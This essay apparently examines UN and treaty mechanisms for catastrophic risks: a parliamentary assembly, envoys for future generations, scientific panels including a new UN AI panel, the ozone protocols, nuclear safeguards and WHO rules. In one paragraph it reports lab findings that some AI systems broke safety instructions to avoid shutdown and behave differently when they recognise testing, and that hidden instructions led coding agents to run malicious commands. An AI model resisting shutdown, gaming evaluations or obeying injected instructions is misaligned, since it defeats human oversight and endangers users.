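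The precedent is the European Parliament, which began in 1952 as an assembly of 78 national parliamentarians for the coal and steel community. Voters first elected its members directly in 1979. In 1993 it gained an equal say with governments over some laws. If a UN assembly began work in 2030 and developed at the same pace, it would hold its first elections in 2057 and gain an equal say over some laws in 2071.

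The comparison is too generous to the UN. From its first day, the European assembly could dismiss the community's executive, so it was never purely advisory. The founding treaty allowed for direct elections, so governments had agreed to the second stage before the first began. The community also made binding law, which gave parliamentarians a reason to demand a say in it and citizens a reason to care. The UN makes very little binding law, and most of that comes from the Security Council.

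A bigger difference is that all six founding members were democracies. Many UN members are not, and their governments would pick delegates who voted as instructed. China would get one of the largest delegations under any rule based on population. Campaigners reply that delegates controlled by their governments would still meet independent ones, and that competitive elections could spread. Elections might spread, but until then an assembly with legislative powers would give authoritarian governments extra votes and the appearance of a popular mandate.

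The Pan-African Parliament may be a closer comparison. It opened in 2004 as an advisory body of members from national parliaments, in a region that includes both democracies and dictatorships. In 2014 African leaders adopted a protocol to give it some legislative powers, but ten years later too few states had ratified it for it to take effect, so the parliament was still advisory.

Even in that form, a UN assembly would cost little compared with most of what the UN does, and it could do some good by exposing governments to questions they do not choose. The case for it should rest on those two points, because its supporters cannot count on it developing as the European Parliament did. The later steps in that development followed from treaties and laws that the UN does not have.

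### Speaking for people not yet born

Human extinction would harm future people, who cannot vote, lobby, sue or withhold taxes. Governments may therefore neglect dangers whose effects would come mostly after the next election. Several proposals would make someone at the UN responsible for defending future people's interests.

The most ambitious proposal would reuse the Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six main organs. The Council supervised territories on their way to independence or self-government, and it suspended its work in 1994 after the last of them, Palau, became independent. It still formally exists. Its only members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, who have no veto there because it decides by simple majority. Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed in 1997 that it look after the global environment and common areas such as the oceans. In *Our Common Agenda*,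 Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that it act on behalf of future generations.

Repurposing the Trusteeship Council to represent future generations is attractive because a main UN organ would have more standing than another committee. But the Charter ties the Council's membership and duties to trust territories, so a real change would need an amendment and the consent of the Security Council's five permanent members. Leaders agreed in 2005 to delete the Trusteeship Council from the Charter but have not done so. By 2023 Guterres was suggesting a new intergovernmental forum for future generations, and the Pact for the Future contains no action on the Trusteeship Council. Reformers who want such a forum would do better to ask the General Assembly for a subsidiary body, which would have less prestige but could exist within a year or two.

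A special envoy would be easier still to create, since the Secretary-General can appoint one. The envoy would advise UN bodies, promote long-term planning and draw attention to decisions that shift burdens onto later generations. A draft for the 2012 Rio conference on sustainable development proposed a stronger post, a High Commissioner for Future Generations, but governments reduced this to a request for a report. Guterres had still not appointed an envoy in March 2025, and his successor will decide how much access and staff the envoy gets.

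States have adopted only one of these proposals as a text, the Declaration on Future Generations. In it, they promise to use science and foresight, consider the long-term effects of their decisions and avoid causing foreseeable harm to future generations. The declaration is not binding, and it gives no person or body the right to complain on behalf of future people or to delay a decision that endangers them.

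The Declaration has led to very little so far. By February 2026 the UN had not begun work on the report meant to prepare the 2028 review. Some governments may have changed their planning because of the Declaration, but this would be hard to prove, since those most likely to do so already had foresight offices.

Future people cannot choose their own spokesperson, so people alive today must do it. Nobody knows what later generations will want on most questions, and an envoy could easily present ordinary political opinions as the views of future people. Existential risk is the easiest case, because people in the future presumably want to exist and to live in a functioning world. An envoy who concentrated on such risks could therefore claim to represent them more credibly than one who tried to speak for them on every subject.

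Some countries have tried similar posts. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could demand information and comment on bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. Hungary's commissioner, appointed in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court, but within four years a new constitutional order reduced the post to deputy ombudsman. Wales has had a commissioner with weaker powers since 2016, and the office has survived. Three cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that legislators more readily tolerate a commissioner who cannot obstruct them.

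The Welsh commissioner does have one power that a UN envoy could use. A public body that receives a formal recommendation from the commissioner must publish a response and give reasons if it does not comply. The General Assembly could impose the same duty on the UN's secretariat, and on the funds and programmes it controls, by an ordinary resolution. The specialised agencies would have to agree to it separately, and governments could still ignore the envoy.

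## Scientific panels and risk reports as a first step

Governments that refuse to give up a vote or a veto will often agree to a scientific panel. A panel costs little, particularly if its scientists work unpaid, and states remain free to ignore it. The General Assembly can create one by an ordinary resolution. Reformers hope that governments will find it harder to reject common rules once they agree on the facts. The UN's advisory body on AI reasoned similarly. It spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments needed a scientific basis for their talks, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

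### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Its members are governments. The United States had pressed for this, partly because some of its officials distrusted the small group of independent scientists then advising on greenhouse gases.

The member governments decide to produce each report, sometimes at the request of the states in the climate convention. They agree on an outline and nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors responded to more than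 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then meet for a week or more to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend and can refuse changes that the science does not support. The delegates accept the much longer full report without editing it. A complete set of reports takes five to eight years.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to deny a finding later, because its own delegates agreed to the sentence. But any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

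Several of the IPCC's reports preceded major agreements. Its first, in 1990, contributed to the climate convention of 1992, and its second, in 1995, to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Kyoto set binding targets only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. The fourth report appeared in 2007 and the panel shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize, but the Copenhagen summit two years later ended without a binding treaty. The fifth report preceded the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets, and the sixth preceded a non-binding call in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but there is no way to test this.

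A government may feel little obligation to stand by a summary it has approved. In Paris, states asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming, and approved its summary in October 2018. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the United States announced it was leaving the IPCC.

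### An AI panel created by the Assembly

States promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have asked for a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

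The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They synthesise existing research and have no power to test AI systems or demand data from companies. They must leave out military uses of AI.

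The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people to the Assembly, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. UN employees could not serve, but employees of AI companies and governments could. Guterres says in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. China, Germany and the United States each have two nationals on the panel.

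The United States had decided to object by the time the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, and it requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

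According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate, but the United States may have feared that shared findings would lead to shared rules, as reformers expect. That theory may deserve less confidence. Ukraine complained more narrowly that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the appointments but urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

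### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) concluded that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. It cited research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It warned that the gap between these abilities and the methods for managing their risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

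Its main safety concern was AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Attackers have also hidden instructions in documents and code to make widely used coding agents run malicious commands, succeeding in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

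The panel also raised concerns about safeguards. The leading developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, without standard tests or outside verification. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Developers have the most power to prevent misuse when they keep a model closed, though the panel judged even this insufficient. Once they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), they can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI and found that they rarely include measurement of their effects.

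The panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. When the report came out, the panel's co-chair Bengio said that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). That is a serious warning, but it is compatible with a high or a low probability of disaster, and the panel did not estimate that probability.

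The panel calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The panel faces the same dilemma, which helps explain why it wrote its first report in about four months. It has left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The speed also led to small inconsistencies. For instance, the report's summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those of 1945, while a later chapter uses 1940 for what is evidently the same comparison.

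### The meeting in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the event as the first meeting of all the UN's members devoted to governing AI.

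The Dialogue produced no rules, and its format made rules unlikely. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a non-negotiating forum where governments, companies and others exchange views. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a non-binding summary that recorded some convergence on narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. Guterres had asked for progress on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, but the meeting set no red lines. *The Internet Had a North Star*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes only a polite, surface-level consensus.

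Most governments also came to Geneva with concerns other than catastrophe. Developing countries have pressed for access to AI and a say in how others govern it, and China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. These demands are reasonable for countries that own few data centres, but they mean that many governments may support the Dialogue without supporting limits on the most dangerous systems.

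Camelli and de Mooij wanted the first two Dialogues to lead to a roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. The closest provision in resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

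### How independent the panel is

The International AI Safety Report is a close rival to the AI panel. Governments commissioned the report at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Two UN bodies, 1988 | General Assembly, 2025 | AI summit, 2023 |
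| Who chooses the authors | Elected bureau, from nominations | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | Chair and a British-run secretariat |
| Who controls the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary | Panel members | Chair and authors, with advice from governments' nominees |
| Scope | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks |
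| Pace | Five to eight years for a full set | One report a year | About one report a year |

No government had to approve the AI panel's text. Its members promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. The panel can therefore publish quickly and say things that governments dislike. But a government can more easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates never accepted. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but it did not record who disagreed about what. Publishing its procedures, as Britain requested, would help with this.

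The panel's finances are less secure. The Assembly told the UN to support it within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, paid for much of the early work. None of these donors appears to have influenced the findings, but a panel that depends on a few donors could lose its staff if those donors stopped giving.

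The IPCC has an advantage over both AI reports because much of the evidence on climate comes from public satellites, weather stations and universities, while companies hold much of the important evidence on frontier AI. A panel that can only synthesise existing research has to wait for the companies to publish that evidence.

The UN panel has so far added little science beyond the International AI Safety Report. It cites that report for the evidence dilemma, so the two are not independent confirmation of each other. However, governments outside the leading AI powers may trust the UN panel's membership more. The panel's co-chairs describe its report as a common baseline for all countries, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded. The potential for wider trust is a good reason to have the panel, provided the two efforts divide the work sensibly. The Safety Report could continue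 to follow the technical research, while the UN panel could explain it to governments and record where experts from different regions disagree.

### A survey of global risks

Guterres's proposal for a regular report on global risks led to the first UN Global Risk Report, published in July 2025. The report is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people from governments, international organisations, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries. They rated the importance of 28 risks and the world's preparedness for each. Risks that scored high on importance and low on preparedness counted as global vulnerabilities.

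Misinformation and disinformation ranked as the risk for which the world was least prepared relative to its importance. Environmental dangers, including a failure to act on climate change, also ranked high. Respondents thought joint action by governments would be the most effective response to most risks.

The survey is useful evidence of what worries people who deal with international institutions, but weak evidence of which risks are largest. The sample averages about eight people per country and is not a random selection of the public or of specialists in each risk. People who work with the UN are likely to favour joint action, and they may share the bias Day describes towards dangers they have lived through. A low rank for an engineered pandemic would not show that one was unlikely or mild. A later edition could add specialists' separate estimates of probability and deaths, with their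 reasoning, and compare them with the survey.

### The panel on nuclear war

The UN last published a major study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Ireland and New Zealand for a new one. It asked an independent panel of 21 scientists to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, locally and worldwide. Guterres appointed the members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027.

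In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states, including China, voted for the proposal and 30, including the United States, abstained. Only Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Britain argued that the world already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be. That is true of blast and radiation, but scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce, how long it would stay in the atmosphere and how far harvests would fall. Governments would need estimates of all three to plan food supplies, even if the report had no effect on disarmament.

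The nuclear panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war, and the AI panel may not examine military AI. The danger that AI in early-warning or command systems could help to start a nuclear war therefore falls largely outside both mandates. The Assembly could ask for a joint study, but it would first have to relax the limit in resolution 79/325, and the military powers might resist that change.

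### Whether shared evidence produces shared rules

Some evidence suggests that science can change the minds of powerful people. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek arms reductions in the 1980s. But this was his own recollection, and the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to spend less on weapons.

The ozone treaties are harder to reconcile with the claim. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. They had a credible theory, alarming measurements and a problem that industry could afford to solve. With climate change, governments have had much stronger evidence for decades and have done less, because cutting emissions costs more and threatens more powerful interests.

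An example shows why the kind of evidence matters. Suppose ten countries can prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50 units, and each can contribute 10. If everyone knows that prevention takes exactly 100 units and the other nine have paid, the last country will pay 10 to save itself 50. Now suppose the amount required could be anything from 0 to 200 with equal probability. The last country's 10 units then reduce the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 units to it. It does better by not paying, and each of the other countries has the same incentive.

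Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea in laboratory games with real money. Groups that knew the threshold for avoiding a shared loss mostly reached it, while groups that knew only a wide range mostly failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference. The players were students competing for small sums, so the result may not apply to governments, but it suggests that a panel would help most if it could tell states exactly where the danger begins. The AI panel cannot do this because no one knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control. States may also never agree on such a threshold in advance.

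Rules can depend on evidence even if evidence alone is not enough to produce them. States could hardly agree to limit a dangerous AI capability without a common way to measure it. A panel that developed shared definitions and tests would make later agreements easier to write and verify, whether they created a treaty or a new AI agency. But the panel would not give governments a reason to accept rules they expected to gain from avoiding.

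By late 2026 there was little sign that the AI panel had changed any major government's policy. Bengio spoke to the Security Council in September, but the attack on Hugging Face probably did more than the report to put frontier AI on the Council's agenda. The United States still opposed global regulation. Speeches that praise the panel will be poor evidence of its influence, because governments can praise it without changing their policies.

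Better evidence would be a government adopting the panel's definition of an AI incident in its own law, or requiring companies to give the panel private test results. The strongest evidence would be if the United States or China changed its position against its earlier interests and officials attributed the change to a particular finding. Researchers could start recording now what each government says about testing, incident reporting and limits on AI, before the panel's first full report in 2027. They could then compare those statements with what the same governments accept in the talks on common understandings. If those understandings only repeat the themes of the Geneva summary, the panel will have informed governments but not yet changed their positions.

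## Treaties that begin weak and are strengthened

The Vienna Convention of 1985, the first treaty on the ozone layer, did not limit any chemicals. Within eleven years, nearly all industrial countries had stopped using CFCs, the main gases destroying the layer. Governments achieved this by adding to the treaty in steps, and many reformers hope to deal with engineered pathogens and AI in the same way. States have also developed rules on nuclear material and disease outbreaks gradually, though much more slowly and with more mixed results.

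### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. States responded eleven years later with a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves most binding duties to later agreements, usually *protocols*. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was the first to limit CFCs, and states have amended it five times.

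| Year | Step | Main duty added | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperate on research and share data | The 1974 warning |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s; freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 |
| 1990 | London changes | End CFC use by 2000; limit two solvents; pay poorer countries' costs | Firm evidence that CFCs caused the hole |
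| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End CFC use by 1996; limit HCFCs, the first substitutes | Signs of ozone loss over northern countries |
| 1997 | Montreal Amendment | License imports and exports | Smuggling of CFCs |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Ban one new chemical; limit production of HCFCs | New ozone-destroying products |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut HFCs, later substitutes, by 80 to 85 per cent | Evidence that HFCs were warming the climate |

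Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme during the first negotiations, called the Montreal Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement. He explained that modest first cuts gave governments the confidence to accept larger ones, according to *Climate action whose time is here*, a New Indian Express opinion piece by two campaigners for such treaties. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The campaigners expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

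### Tighter limits without new ratifications

Confidence would have achieved less if every tighter limit had needed a new round of ratification. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), contains a faster procedure called adjustment:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the substitutes and the costs at least every four years.
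2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

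Parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted its first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The fastest amendment to the UN Charter took more than twice as long as these eight months.

The requirement for two majorities resembles Hudson's binding triad on a smaller scale, because neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps them reach consensus, since a government that holds out may lose the vote.

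Adjustments can change the limits only on substances that the treaty already covers. To control a new group of substances, states need an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. Some states join many years after others. The Verdragenbank's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists Algeria as joining one of the amendments in 1992 and Angola as joining it in 2011.

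### Trade bans and the fund

The Montreal Protocol used trade bans to give states a strong reason to join. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-members too. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. A member that has not accepted the limits on a particular substance counts as a non-member for trade in that substance, so the bans also encourage members to ratify amendments.

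China and India stayed out of the 1987 protocol at first because they expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply, but offered them only technical assistance. In 1990 states agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that poorer countries incur by complying. Richer members finance it according to the UN's scale of dues, and a committee with equal numbers of richer and poorer members oversees the spending. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

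Developing countries also gained some protection if the money did not arrive. A government that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that inadequate funding prevents it from complying. The other members must consider its case and cannot begin proceedings against it in the meantime. This ties developing countries' compliance to the fund and gives rich countries a reason to keep paying.

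That bargain is now under strain. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks in Kigali in November 2026. The parties agreed on $695 million, according to a later allAfrica report, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Only $360 million of this is new money. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years.

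The treaty also has no inspectors. Members report their own production and trade, and a committee considers cases of non-compliance. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop using CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its CFC factories by the end of 2000. Help and mild penalties were enough because Russia had already admitted the problem.

Air measurements can provide a check on treaty members that do not allow other checks. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, where the authorities then closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell. KT Press describes a similar gap, which governments have not yet explained, between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants.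 Few other dangerous activities leave a trace that is so easy to measure, and an engineered pathogen may leave none until it infects someone.

All UN members have ratified the original ozone treaties, but 22 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had not ratified the Kigali Amendment in November 2026. The 22 include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Iran says that American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure have delayed ratification, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38*. The ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment does not begin until 2033, so a government still loses little by waiting.

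### Nuclear safeguards

Governments took much longer to build an inspection system for nuclear material. In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would promote its peaceful use. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

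The IAEA's statute gave inspectors access to "all places and data", but only for projects that the agency assisted or that states voluntarily placed under its supervision. Most countries bought their reactors directly from the United States or another supplier, so the agency had little to inspect. Its inspections, which began in 1962, covered individual reactors and batches of material, so a government could open one reactor to inspectors and build a bomb with the output of another.

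France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. These tests, and the Cuban missile crisis between them, persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union that they had a common interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They led the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, known as full-scope safeguards. The five states with a recognised right to nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament but did not have to accept inspections.

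Under full-scope safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The first full-scope agreement, with Finland, took effect in 1972. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own. France and China did not join until 1992.

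Iraq showed that a country could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections and still pursue a bomb. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to submit to much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had hidden some of the work at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. The inspectors had followed their usual practice of checking the material that Iraq declared, and had not searched the other buildings.

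The IAEA responded first with a conversion, using its existing powers more fully, for example by testing dust from declared sites for traces of secret work. It then added a layer in 1997, when its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, for measures that needed states' consent. A state that accepts it must report on activities from uranium mining to nuclear waste and on related research. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and, under certain conditions, take samples elsewhere. More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed one as of 2025. Iran signed in 2003, stopped applying the protocol in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

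North Korea shows that a state can leave a treaty rather than comply with it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its inspection agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993, North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the end of 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

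The inspectors' samples had exposed North Korea's false declaration within months. But the treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and only the Security Council could punish North Korea for leaving. China did not want to put heavy pressure on its neighbour, and the Council imposed its first sanctions only after the nuclear test. Better verification gives other governments warning, but they still have to agree on how to respond.

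Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Safeguards are part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan.

### Rules on disease outbreaks

The World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, adopted the International Health Regulations in 1969 to replace older quarantine rules. States had to report cases of cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever, but by 1981 only the first three remained on the list. If a government denied an outbreak, WHO could not act publicly on information from journalists or doctors. Governments had good reason to deny outbreaks. When India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and banned its exports, which cost India well over a billion dollars.

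WHO's members had already decided in 1995 to revise the regulations but made little progress until SARS spread from China in 2002 and 2003. China had concealed the outbreak for months. In 2005, the members adopted regulations that cover almost any serious health event, including new diseases and chemical or radioactive releases. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a potential international emergency, and WHO can ask it to confirm reports from other sources. States also promised to develop a basic ability to detect and respond to outbreaks.

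The 2005 regulations gave the Director-General of WHO the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults a committee of experts but makes the final decision, and the country where the outbreak began has no veto. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. A declaration lets WHO recommend measures on travel, trade and treatment, but governments may ignore them. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020 and advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway.

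The process for amending the regulations is more unusual than the declaration. The World Health Assembly can adopt amendments by majority, and any party that does not reject them or register a reservation by a deadline is treated as having consented and is bound by them.

Suppose that, of 200 states, 120 support a rule, 20 oppose it and 60 do not care enough to act. An ordinary treaty would bind only the 120 supporters, while an opt-out rule would also bind the 60 indifferent states, for a total of 180. Under a procedure like Montreal's, a vote could bind all 200, because the supporters would have 86 per cent of the votes cast and, presumably, a majority in each group. An opt-out rule therefore binds states that are not paying attention, but it does little about opposition, and a few determined opponents may be the states whose participation matters most.

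The 2024 amendments fit this pattern. In response to COVID-19, members created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", strengthened promises of help for poorer countries and set up a committee to support compliance. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, without any of them having to ratify. The United States had rejected them that July, and left WHO in January 2026 as part of a broader wave of withdrawals.

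### The unfinished pandemic treaty

WHO's members negotiated the Pandemic Agreement separately from the regulations. They adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Italy, Poland and Russia. The United States took no part. The agreement commits governments to better prevention and surveillance, but it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Unlike the regulations, it binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

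Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement yet because they have not finished its annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The annex was due in May 2026, but members extended the deadline by a year.

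The main dispute is about how to make companies keep their side of the bargain. Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which companies had used the data, or hold them to a contract. They have a strong case, since they would give up their samples at once but receive vaccines only if a promise was kept later. The opposing worry is that paperwork could slow research when even a few days' delay matters.

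Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September members were still discussing which pathogens the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should work. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. After another round in November, members aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

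WHO's tobacco treaty took effect 21 months after its adoption, and it needed only 40 ratifications. If members finish the annex on time and ratify at the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The agreement would still have no inspectors and no penalties for a government that hid an outbreak.

### How long verification and enforcement took

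The three cases look very different if we count the years from the first agreement to a serious means of checking or enforcing it.

| Case | First agreement | Verification or enforcement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Trade bans against outsiders, 1990 | 5 |
| Nuclear material | IAEA statute, 1956 | Inspection of all declared material, 1972 | 16 |
| Nuclear material | IAEA statute, 1956 | Authority to search more widely for undeclared work, 1997 | 41 |
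| Pandemics | International Health Regulations, 1969 | None by late 2026 | 57 so far |

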